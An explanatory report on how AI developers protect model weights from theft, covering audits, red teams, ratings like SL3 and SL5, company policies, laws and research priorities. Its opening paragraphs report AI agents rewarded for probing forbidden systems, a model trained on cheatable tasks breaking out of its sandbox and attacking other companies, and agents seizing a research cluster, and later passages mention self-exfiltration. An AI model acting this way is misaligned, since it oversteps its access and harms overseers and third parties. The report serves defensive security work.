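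Faulty operations may also have helped make the models misaligned. OpenAI found that one training run for its research model had rewarded agents for probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and that the agents did so more often as training went on. Anthropic tested the idea by training a model on 80 of the company's own training tasks that models could cheat on. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies. The same model before this training, and several released Anthropic models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

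That experiment is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of behaviour, but weaker evidence that the released models are safe, because another AI model simulated every result the tested models received, and a model may act differently on real systems. Anthropic also accepts that cheating in training is not the only cause, and that its checks still miss some flawed tasks.

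## How security is tested, rated and audited

Most public information about weight security comes from developers, who describe their controls but rarely publish evidence of how well those controls work. Such evidence can take several forms, some of which are much weaker than they seem.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist of controls | The developer has introduced a control | Exceptions; controls that don't work |
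| Certificate | An auditor found that the company met a general standard | Systems outside the certificate's scope; attackers the standard doesn't consider |
| Penetration test | Certain flaws exist | Flaws the testers had no time or permission to look for |
| Red team with a set goal and budget | What that budget can achieve from a given starting point | Richer attackers; forbidden methods |
| Bug bounty | Flaws that outsiders found and chose to report | Internal systems; flaws worth more to a thief |
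| Continuous measurement | Whether a control is working today | Weaknesses nobody thought to measure |
| Outside audit with access | Whether internal evidence supports the company's claims | Anything the company withholds |

Anthropic's ten published controls are a checklist, so readers can't tell how strictly the company applies them.

ISO 27001, one of the best-known security certificates, requires an outside auditor to confirm that a company manages its security risks systematically. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so it may leave out the research cluster that holds the newest weights. The company also assesses its own risks, and the standard doesn't require it to withstand attacks by a foreign intelligence service.

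Auditors usually examine a sample of records. If engineers bypassed the approval rule for 2 per cent of 2,000 requests to access the weights, an auditor who checks 25 requests at random has only about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one bypass (1 − 0.98²⁵). Checking 150 raises the chance to about 95 per cent.

The main advantage of continuous measurement is that a program can check all 2,000 requests as they happen. It also detects rule changes. LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule in the week of the October attack, so an audit a month earlier would have found the stricter rule. A developer protecting weights could track how many accounts have standing access, how much outbound data it can't explain, and how long its staff take to notice a practice theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a plan to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs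 for security threats and suspicious insiders. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's figures or get access to the logs.

Penetration testers look for as many flaws as they can in a system a company has agreed to let them attack. A red team instead pursues one goal, such as stealing a dummy file that has the same protection as the real weights, often without most of the defenders knowing about the exercise. The result is hard to interpret unless the report also gives the team's budget, its starting point and the methods it was forbidden to use. For example, a developer might report that six people, starting with an ordinary employee's laptop, reached the file in seven weeks and that the defenders noticed in the eighth week. If the developer repeats the exercise every year, it can see whether the theft is getting harder.

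Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI paid Xint $6,000 for reporting a flaw that exposed its models' reasoning, but a thief might pay far more for a way to reach the weights. A lack of reports can mean that few people looked for flaws, particularly in internal systems that outsiders can't legally attack.

If two groups search the same system independently, a developer can estimate how many flaws neither has found. Suppose an internal team finds 20 flaws and bounty hunters find 15, with 5 in common. The bounty hunters found a quarter of the team's flaws. If their 15 are also a quarter of all the flaws, there are 60 in total. The two groups found 30 between them, so another 30 remain. The real total is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy flaws and so overlap more than they would by chance.

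Anthropic's goal is for its internal testers to be better at finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. A developer could set a similar goal for testing the systems that hold its weights.

### Why a hired team's failure says little about a state

A penetration test by three people over four weeks takes 12 person-weeks. RAND's OC4 attacker has 100 specialists for a year, or about 5,000 person-weeks, more than 400 times as much. An OC5 operation with 1,000 people over three years would have about 12,500 times as much as the test.

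A state can also use methods that a hired team can't. It can bribe or threaten an employee, place an agent in the company years in advance, break into a supplier, and use zero-days it has saved for an important target. A developer can't authorise testers to blackmail its staff or attack another company, and few testers would use up a valuable zero-day on a routine contract.

The effect of these limits on the evidence is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a particular state could steal its weights. If the state could, a hired team would also find a way 20 per cent of the time, and if the state couldn't, the team would always fail. After the team fails, the developer should lower its estimate to 44 per cent:

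0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.44

If the team were good enough to succeed 80 per cent of the time, its failure would lower the estimate to 17 per cent. A failed attack is therefore stronger evidence of security when the attackers are more capable, but developers rarely publish enough detail for anyone to judge how capable they were.

A developer can make up for some of the difference by giving the testers a head start. It can give them an administrator's password, or tell them to assume they have a zero-day in a particular program, and then see whether the next layer of defence stops them. This tests the inner layers without anyone bribing an employee. But it can miss a weakness that defeats several layers at once, such as a flaw in a login service they all depend on.

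A successful attack is stronger evidence about a company's security than a failed one, even if the attackers had few resources. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported in September that three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, had broken into OpenAI. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker also reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. Both cases show that attackers can get past a leading developer's outer defences without a state's resources, but not that they could have reached the weights, which is harder.

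The Hacktron case also suggests that security ratings go out of date. RAND's attacker classes depend partly on the number of people in an operation. If AI lets three people do what used to take ten, a developer could keep every control in place and still fall below its old security level. A red team's budget can go out of date in the same way, so its members should have access to the best AI models an attacker could use.

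### The dispute over SL3

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, including China's. According to two people familiar with the matter, the reviews rated both companies at or just below SL3, the level that should stop criminal groups but not skilled state hackers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters could not independently verify the report.

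Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, rated them slightly lower, as "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates leading developers' security as "broadly equivalent" to SL3.

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's account of the reviews, saying RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a serious objection to a precise rating, because an assessor without access can't see how many people can reach the weights or how often staff bypass a control. The rating could be too low if Anthropic has good controls that it keeps secret, or too high if its published controls have more exceptions than RAND assumed.

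The objection matters much less to whether Anthropic could stop a state. According to Faisal, Anthropic accepts in its August risk report that neither it nor any other frontier developer can yet stop state attackers who combine new zero-days, though it is investing heavily in becoming able to do so. RAND and Anthropic therefore agree that the company is below SL4, and the dispute is about whether it fully meets SL3.

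Anthropic's own policy offers some support for the lower rating, because its ASL-3 protections exclude many of the insiders whom SL3 should probably stop. Anthropic may still stop many of them in practice, since an exclusion only means that it doesn't promise to. But a reviewer with no inside information could reasonably conclude from the policy that the company was slightly below SL3.

Better evidence about OpenAI's security came in July, when its own agents took control of one of its research clusters, in effect an unplanned red-team test. The agents had an advantage over an outside thief because they started inside the network, but SL3 security is supposed to withstand insiders too. OpenAI reports that nobody took any weights, and it has since changed many of its controls, so the incident is a poor guide to its security in December.

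A single rating for a whole company also hides differences between its models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the rating applies to the companies rather than their models. After the July incident, OpenAI moved one research model's weights to restricted storage, so that model may now be much harder to steal than the others.

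Better ratings would be expensive. Rosen says the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their supply chains and let fewer employees see sensitive information (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These measures could slow the development of new models. Rosen also wants the US government to give developers classified threat assessments and specialist help. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks that developers could do much more and that the government should require them to.

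### What companies aim for

Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. In its July 2026 policy, both depend on a model's capabilities.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep at least its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
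| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply at least ASL-3 protections to more uses | Roughly SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Ambitious research on new security methods; logs of all critical AI development | Roughly SL4, and protection against insiders up to the chief executive |

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now says it can't commit to the recommendations on its own, because a developer that paused to improve its safety measures could fall behind less careful rivals. But if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

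Anthropic's reasoning is only partly convincing for weight security. If a rival has an equally good model and weaker defences, a thief will probably steal the rival's model, so SL4 at Anthropic would prevent little harm. But this doesn't apply to a company with the best model, because a thief can't get an equally good one elsewhere. Anthropic's exception covers that company only if its lead is clear and its model can automate AI research.

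The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also bases its recommended security levels on what a model can do. It recommends security in line with SL2 for models that give significant help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that can automate it. These recommendations are closer to Anthropic's than they look. The SL2 recommendation for weapons roughly corresponds to the first row of the table, where Anthropic also asks for protection only against opportunistic thieves. Both companies recommend SL4 once a model can automate AI research.

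Neither company's recommendation shows what security level the company has reached. Anthropic commits to discussing in its risk reports whether its models have crossed the thresholds in its policy and, where relevant, whether its protections meet the matching recommendations. This is more useful than a target alone, but it is still the company's own assessment.

### What outsiders can check

Public scorecards help readers compare companies' promises. AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index rate developers' safety practices mainly from published documents, and the Index also uses a company questionnaire. Neither project inspects the servers that hold the weights, so a company with mediocre security may outscore a more secure one by disclosing more.

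Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. Under its policy, Anthropic may redact its risk reports to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to explain it briefly, but a reader who knows that a caveat is missing still can't tell how serious it is.

When a risk report is redacted, an outside reviewer can read the full version and publish a judgement about it. Anthropic requires such a review only if the report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and if the redactions keep readers from properly assessing the report's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model meets the first condition. Its board, its chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (an oversight body) can each decide that the redactions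 meet the second. The trust can also request a review at any time.

The reviewer would get the full report, except anything Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons, and would have 30 days to comment. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on work from it and similar companies, and can publish criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. These rules strongly protect the reviewer's independence, but the policy asks for experience in testing AI models for dangerous abilities, which is a different skill from testing a network. Anthropic can divide a report among several reviewers, so it could give the security section to someone who knows how to break into data centres.

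A reviewer with access to non-public material may reach a different conclusion from the company. Anthropic gave METR such material about its February 2026 argument that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim. The review didn't cover weight security, and nobody has published a comparable one that does.

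Anthropic also plans to have an outside reviewer check about once a year whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewer won't assess the results of those procedures. For example, if the policy requires every risk report to include a section on security, the reviewer can confirm that the section exists even if the controls it describes are weak.

Employees provide another check, since Anthropic shares its full risk reports with at least 200 of them. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. However, sharing the reports exposes the company's weaknesses to more people, including any employee whom a foreign agency has recruited.

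### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The act doesn't set a minimum level of protection. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A company might therefore have no duty under this rule to report that a foreign intelligence service had stolen its model.

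The European Union has a code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the chapter on safety and security must specify which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or self-exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning about it. The code doesn't require a particular RAND security level, so two companies with very different defences could both comply.

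Reporting duties also depend on the developer noticing the theft. A skilled thief who copies the weights may leave no trace, in which case the reporting deadline never starts. Laws that require good detection would therefore help more than laws that shorten the deadline. NIST's draft guidance on AI data centres could help define good detection and other controls, but it does not bind a private company unless a law or contract adopts it.

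### RAND's four compliance models

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared ways to make developers improve their security. They studied seven US security programmes, in industries that include nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They found that these programmes needed capable leadership, clear requirements, and ways to check and enforce compliance. Where any of these was weak, companies were less likely to comply and more likely to have gaps in their security.

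The RAND researchers then designed three compliance schemes for AI developers and described a fourth option without one.

| Model | Who would run it | How it would check developers | What it could do if they failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Department of Commerce, which Congress would have to authorise | Audits, inspections, government penetration tests, quarterly risk reports, incident reports and whistleblowers | Impose penalties, suspend operations or name the company publicly |
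| Authorisation for federal use | An AI extension of FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies | Vulnerability scans, periodic outside audits and incident reports | Suspend or revoke the authorisation |
| Industry certification | A consortium of developers and other interested groups | Vulnerability scans, periodic outside audits and incident reports | Withdraw the certificate or name the company publicly |
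| Self-regulation with government help | Each developer | No compulsory checks | Nothing beyond market pressure |

Mitch and colleagues rate the first model highest for both security and likely compliance, because it would cover every high-risk developer and could set standards meant to stop state attackers. It would also place the heaviest burden on the industry. They rate the federal model in the middle on all three measures. The industry scheme would burden companies less and might win more sincere cooperation, since developers would write the rules. However, it might have to set weaker standards to persuade them to join. Self-regulation would impose no burden and produce uneven results.

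These ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on a few programmes in industries that differ from AI in many ways. The researchers say the choice depends on how dangerous one expects AI to become. Someone who expects a catastrophe will accept burdens that would be hard to justify if the main danger were the loss of trade secrets.

The types of evidence in the table give another reason to prefer the first model if the aim is to keep weights from a state. Only that model would make government penetration tests compulsory, and government testers may know methods that foreign agencies use and commercial testers have never seen. Vulnerability scans mainly find publicly known flaws, so they provide almost no evidence of how well a developer would withstand an attacker with zero-days. But compulsory government tests would leave the government with records of every developer's weaknesses, and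 those records would be a valuable target.

The requirements for authorising federal use would depend on how sensitive the government's data was and how much harm a failure could do. They might therefore protect an agency's documents well but do little for the developer's weights, especially those of an internal model that the company never offers to the government.

The fourth model can start without a new law. The government could help write standards, share intelligence, and give developers access to its penetration testers and staff-vetting programmes. This is close to what Rosen recommends. The model's main limitation is that developers can refuse to take part, and those with the weakest security may have the most reason to refuse.

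White House deadlines may soon lead to more outside checks. Leading US developers are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before they have a standard to audit against. How much they learn about weight security will depend on whether they may read access logs, question staff and try to steal a dummy file. Otherwise, a developer could meet the deadline by hiring a firm that only reads its policies.

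## Which research the main agendas put first

An audit can show a developer where its security is weak, but not which weakness to fix first. The order matters because few people do this work. *The AI infrastructure security shortlist*, an online essay, estimates that about 120 people have worked on advancing AI infrastructure security with existential risk in mind, equivalent to 40 to 60 people working full time. By comparison, RAND defines a single OC5 attack operation as involving 1,000 people.

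### Starting with what takes longest

The draft SL5 standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes security staff from leading developers, government specialists and data-centre companies. Thiergart and colleagues list 43 controls in ten families, covering networks, buildings, machines, staff and suppliers. They wrote the controls as additions to the US government's general catalogue, so a company that follows the catalogue can see what is new. The first version covers only controls that take years to put in place, and SL5 needs many others.

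The order matters because developers may learn that they need a protection too late to put it in place. If a secure building takes three years and a developer learns only one year ahead that a model will need it, construction has to start two years before the warning. A new approval rule that takes three months to introduce can wait until the warning comes. The task force therefore wants developers to prepare for SL5 now, without having to operate at that level until they choose to.

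Preparing for SL5 can be worthwhile even if the developer will probably never need it. Suppose preparation costs $500 million, and SL5 has a 10 per cent chance of becoming necessary, in which case it would prevent $20 billion of harm. The expected benefit is $2 billion, four times the cost. But if the developer has only a 20 per cent chance of finishing in time, the expected benefit falls to $400 million, which is less than the cost.

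### A government sprint and a company's repairs

Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, wants the US government to create the same option within two to three years. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* divides the work into hardware, software, personnel, facilities and shared operations. The defence research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure software automatically. The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with zero-days and physical break-ins that commercial testers can't match. The government would first build small pilot data centres that run models but don't train them, then full-scale ones costing tens of billions of dollars.

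Nevo argues for public funding because a company bears only part of the harm from a breach. For example, if a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime.

Anthropic starts with repairs to its existing systems, reasoning that an intruder needs only one weak point, so a company has to get many small things right. It aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of improvements by 1 July 2027, and in spring 2026 it delayed its isolated-network prototypes to work on them. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is building more of its own. These goals bring its list closer to the task force's.

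The Foundation for American Innovation puts standards first, because developers otherwise have to improvise their controls. Common standards are designed for inspecting traffic that enters or leaves a data centre, but a training cluster mostly moves data between its own machines, at volumes that inspection tools may not be able to handle. The standards also include too little guidance on checkpoints, the snapshots that let a training run restart after a fault, although each one is a portable copy of the model. The foundation recommends adding AI-specific controls to existing standards, as NIST has begun to do, and agreeing on terms and response plans for incidents such as weight theft.

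### What surveyed experts chose

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked 14 experts at a workshop to rate the importance of possible projects from 1 to 5. They converted these marks to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so one top mark counts as much as ten of the mark below. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted the existing efforts. They then calculated:

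cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| A tamper-proof module for storing and using weights | 35.54 | 0.03 |
| A public collection of AI security guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The weight module scores four times as high as the guidance collection for importance, but each importance score is divided by a combined figure for effort and existing work, and the module's figure is roughly 300 times the collection's. Someone with a small budget therefore has good reason to write guidance. The module is still worth building, because guidance can't stop a technician from tapping a memory bus.

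The deterrence strategy, which scored highest for importance, would commit the United States to responses such as sanctions if a state stole a model. It needs no new technology, but it works only if someone detects the theft and identifies who did it. Sanctions also won't deter a model from copying itself.

Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells the kinds of testing and auditing that the paper recommends. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The high score for auditing still deserves some caution, although public evidence on developers' security is weak, which is a separate reason to want audits.

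An earlier survey suggests why weight security is hard to fund. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate how important each problem was and whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress on it. Access control scored 4.75 out of 5 for importance but 2.75 for progress, the widest gap of any topic. Preventing self-exfiltration scored 4.00 and 2.75, and confidential computing 4.57 and 3.43. Most of the top-ranked topics overall were tests of dangerous capabilities.

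Only four to seven people rated each of these security topics, and most respondents who gave their background worked in machine learning or computer science. The low scores for progress also depend on the budget in the question, which was $10 million, while Nevo's data centres would cost at least $10 billion. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for supply chains and confidential computing.

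| Problem | Who ranks it high | When work must start | Maturity | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure buildings and isolated networks | Thiergart and colleagues; Nevo | Years before use | Government building rules exist; AI versions are prototypes | Developers, data-centre companies, defence and energy departments |
| Tamper-resistant AI chips | Thiergart and colleagues; Nevo; Gekker and colleagues | Before the chip's design is final | Research designs | Chip makers, with public research money |
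| Confidential computing | Gekker and colleagues; O'Brien and colleagues | Now for current chips; years ahead for new ones | On sale, with known gaps | Chip makers and cloud companies |
| Repairs to existing systems | Anthropic | Now; many take months | Mostly known methods | Each developer |
| Vetting of staff | Thiergart and colleagues; Nevo | Before staff get access; new laws may take longer | Established in government, limited in companies | Developers and security agencies |
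| Standards for AI data centres | Foundation for American Innovation; Gekker and colleagues | Before the next data centres are designed | Drafts | NIST and industry groups |
| Detection of poisoned data | Thiergart and colleagues; O'Brien and colleagues | Now, because nobody knows how long it will take | Unsolved research problem | Developers and universities |

### Whether companies can reach SL5 alone

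The best argument for government help is that companies have limited means of vetting their staff. Under the draft standard, jobs fall into five levels of sensitivity, and applicants complete a disclosure form modelled on the government's own. Staff at the top level have interviews and new checks every 13 months. But a company can use only sources that are legally open to it, so it can't search intelligence files for an applicant's links to a foreign agency. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise says companies may need intelligence agencies' support at the highest levels. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, call the security of leading developers a national security responsibility rather than a private business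 decision.

The counterargument is that government methods could cripple an AI company. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the task force's co-lead, said that US clearances take too long and that many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens. She added that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would make research far too slow. She still thought that SL5 needs the government, but wanted the government to adapt its methods.

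This makes a mixed approach more plausible than either extreme. A company with enough money can build shielded buildings and negotiate with chip makers. It can't obtain classified intelligence or the legal authority to vet people more deeply on its own, so those are the first things to ask a government for.

### Whether one developer should pay while rivals do not

AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) argues that even a safety-minded developer should not adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful companies would then overtake it. If the careful developer falls behind, its well-guarded model is no longer the one that matters. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to lower some safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without them, as long as OpenAI announced the change publicly and stayed more protective than the rival.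 Under Google DeepMind's policy, whether the company adopted its own recommendations might depend on whether others adopted them too.

As with Anthropic's policy, rivals' weak security is a poor excuse for a developer whose model is clearly the best. There is also less to dispute if the developer only prepares the security measures, because although preparing them costs money, most of the delay to research comes when they are switched on. AI Lab Watch suggests another middle course, in which the developer keeps its security substantially better than rivals', is ready to prove it, says publicly that the race is making everyone less secure, and tries to agree on joint improvements.

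A legal minimum would help because no company it covers could gain an advantage by ignoring it. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* reports that from 1 January 2027 Illinois will require large developers to adopt safeguards against the theft of weights. But requiring safeguards does little to equalise companies' costs unless the law also specifies how strong they must be, and developers abroad may escape it.

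### SL3 everywhere or SL5 for a few

When several developers have similarly capable models, improving security at all of them can reduce the risk of theft more than perfecting it at one. If four developers each have a 30 per cent chance of losing their model's weights in a year, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 76 per cent (1 − 0.7⁴). Making one developer perfectly secure reduces this to 66 per cent, while halving the risk at all four reduces it to 48 per cent.

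AI Lab Watch thought SL3 was appropriate for the models of 2025, since the main worry was that criminals would steal and publish them. Models have since become capable enough to break into other companies, so that judgement may no longer hold. The case for SL3 also weakens if one developer has the only model that can greatly speed up AI research, because the other three developers then hardly matter and SL3 isn't designed to stop a state. AI Lab Watch wants SL5 by that point, because a developer whose model can be stolen immediately can't slow down for safety without the thief overtaking it.

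SL5 is meant to prevent tampering as well as theft. Thiergart argues that it would still be needed if Chinese developers had equally good models of their own, because sabotage would then become more tempting. If two countries are level and AI is rapidly improving AI, disrupting the other side's training run for a few weeks could decide who leads.

These arguments support SL3 everywhere as soon as possible, and SL5 for the first developer whose model can automate research. Nobody knows which developer that will be, so several need to prepare.

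### Secrecy and outside research

Tighter security could also make models harder to check. Under the draft standard, anyone studying a protected model's internal calculations would have to work inside a weight enclave, where interactive programming is banned and code must be tested and signed before it runs. Researchers who normally change a line of code and look at the result would have to wait for each change to be tested and signed. They could develop their methods on a less dangerous model first, but some questions arise only in the strongest model.

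Outside evaluators have even more trouble getting access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that developers restrict access because of security fears, leaving evaluators without the information they need. These fears have some basis, since each evaluator gives thieves another way in, and outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos through a contractor's credentials.

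Hurel and colleagues propose matching security controls to the kind of access a person has to a model. Their framework rates six kinds of access against seven security risks, including model theft and stolen credentials. It draws on 39 experts and had Google's support. Someone who only sends questions to a model needs fewer controls than someone who inspects its internals. The controls include limiting access to what a test requires and ending it on a set date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also includes secure evaluation infrastructure among its topics.

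An evaluator could work inside the developer's network and take out only a report that the developer has reviewed. This protects the weights much better than sending them to the evaluator, but the developer must not be able to use the review to remove criticism. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal on embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026, covering their funding, access and independence.

### A standard for 2028 and a forecast for 2027

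The task force aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029, mainly to protect a developer that is close to automating AI research. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If so, SL5 would arrive about one to three years late. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, accepts in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on the default path automated research will probably come before SL5.

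The first models of this kind will therefore depend for their protection on measures that developers can finish in months, such as cutting the number of accounts with access, lowering egress caps and isolating agents. This supports Anthropic's decision to put repairs first. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by the time such models arrive, but its deadline for most of the repairs, July 2027, may also be too late.

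Long projects still need to start now, because the forecast may prove too early and later models will probably be more dangerous than the first. Automated researchers may speed up writing and checking software, but they will do less to speed up construction or chip manufacturing. The two kinds of work also need mostly different people, although Anthropic's postponement shows that they sometimes compete for the same engineers.

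Nevo's pilot data centres could help in the meantime. They would be smaller than a training site and could house a model that turns out after training to need the strongest protection. They would best suit a model used only for internal research, because such a model needs to send out little data.

Given the forecast and the break-outs of 2026, the task force should also make one change to its order and move work specific to misaligned models to the front. Its draft is meant for a company full of AI researchers, yet the first version has no measures specific to such models. Thiergart and colleagues expect many of the defences against states to work against misaligned models too, and plan to address these models more directly later. Gekker and colleagues already rank rules for what agents may do third in importance.

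Developers could also close the gap by slowing model development. Delaying a dangerous model by six months narrows the gap as much as finishing the security work six months early. Anthropic says that by 15 January 2027 it will publish policy options for controlling the pace of AI development or explain why it has decided not to.
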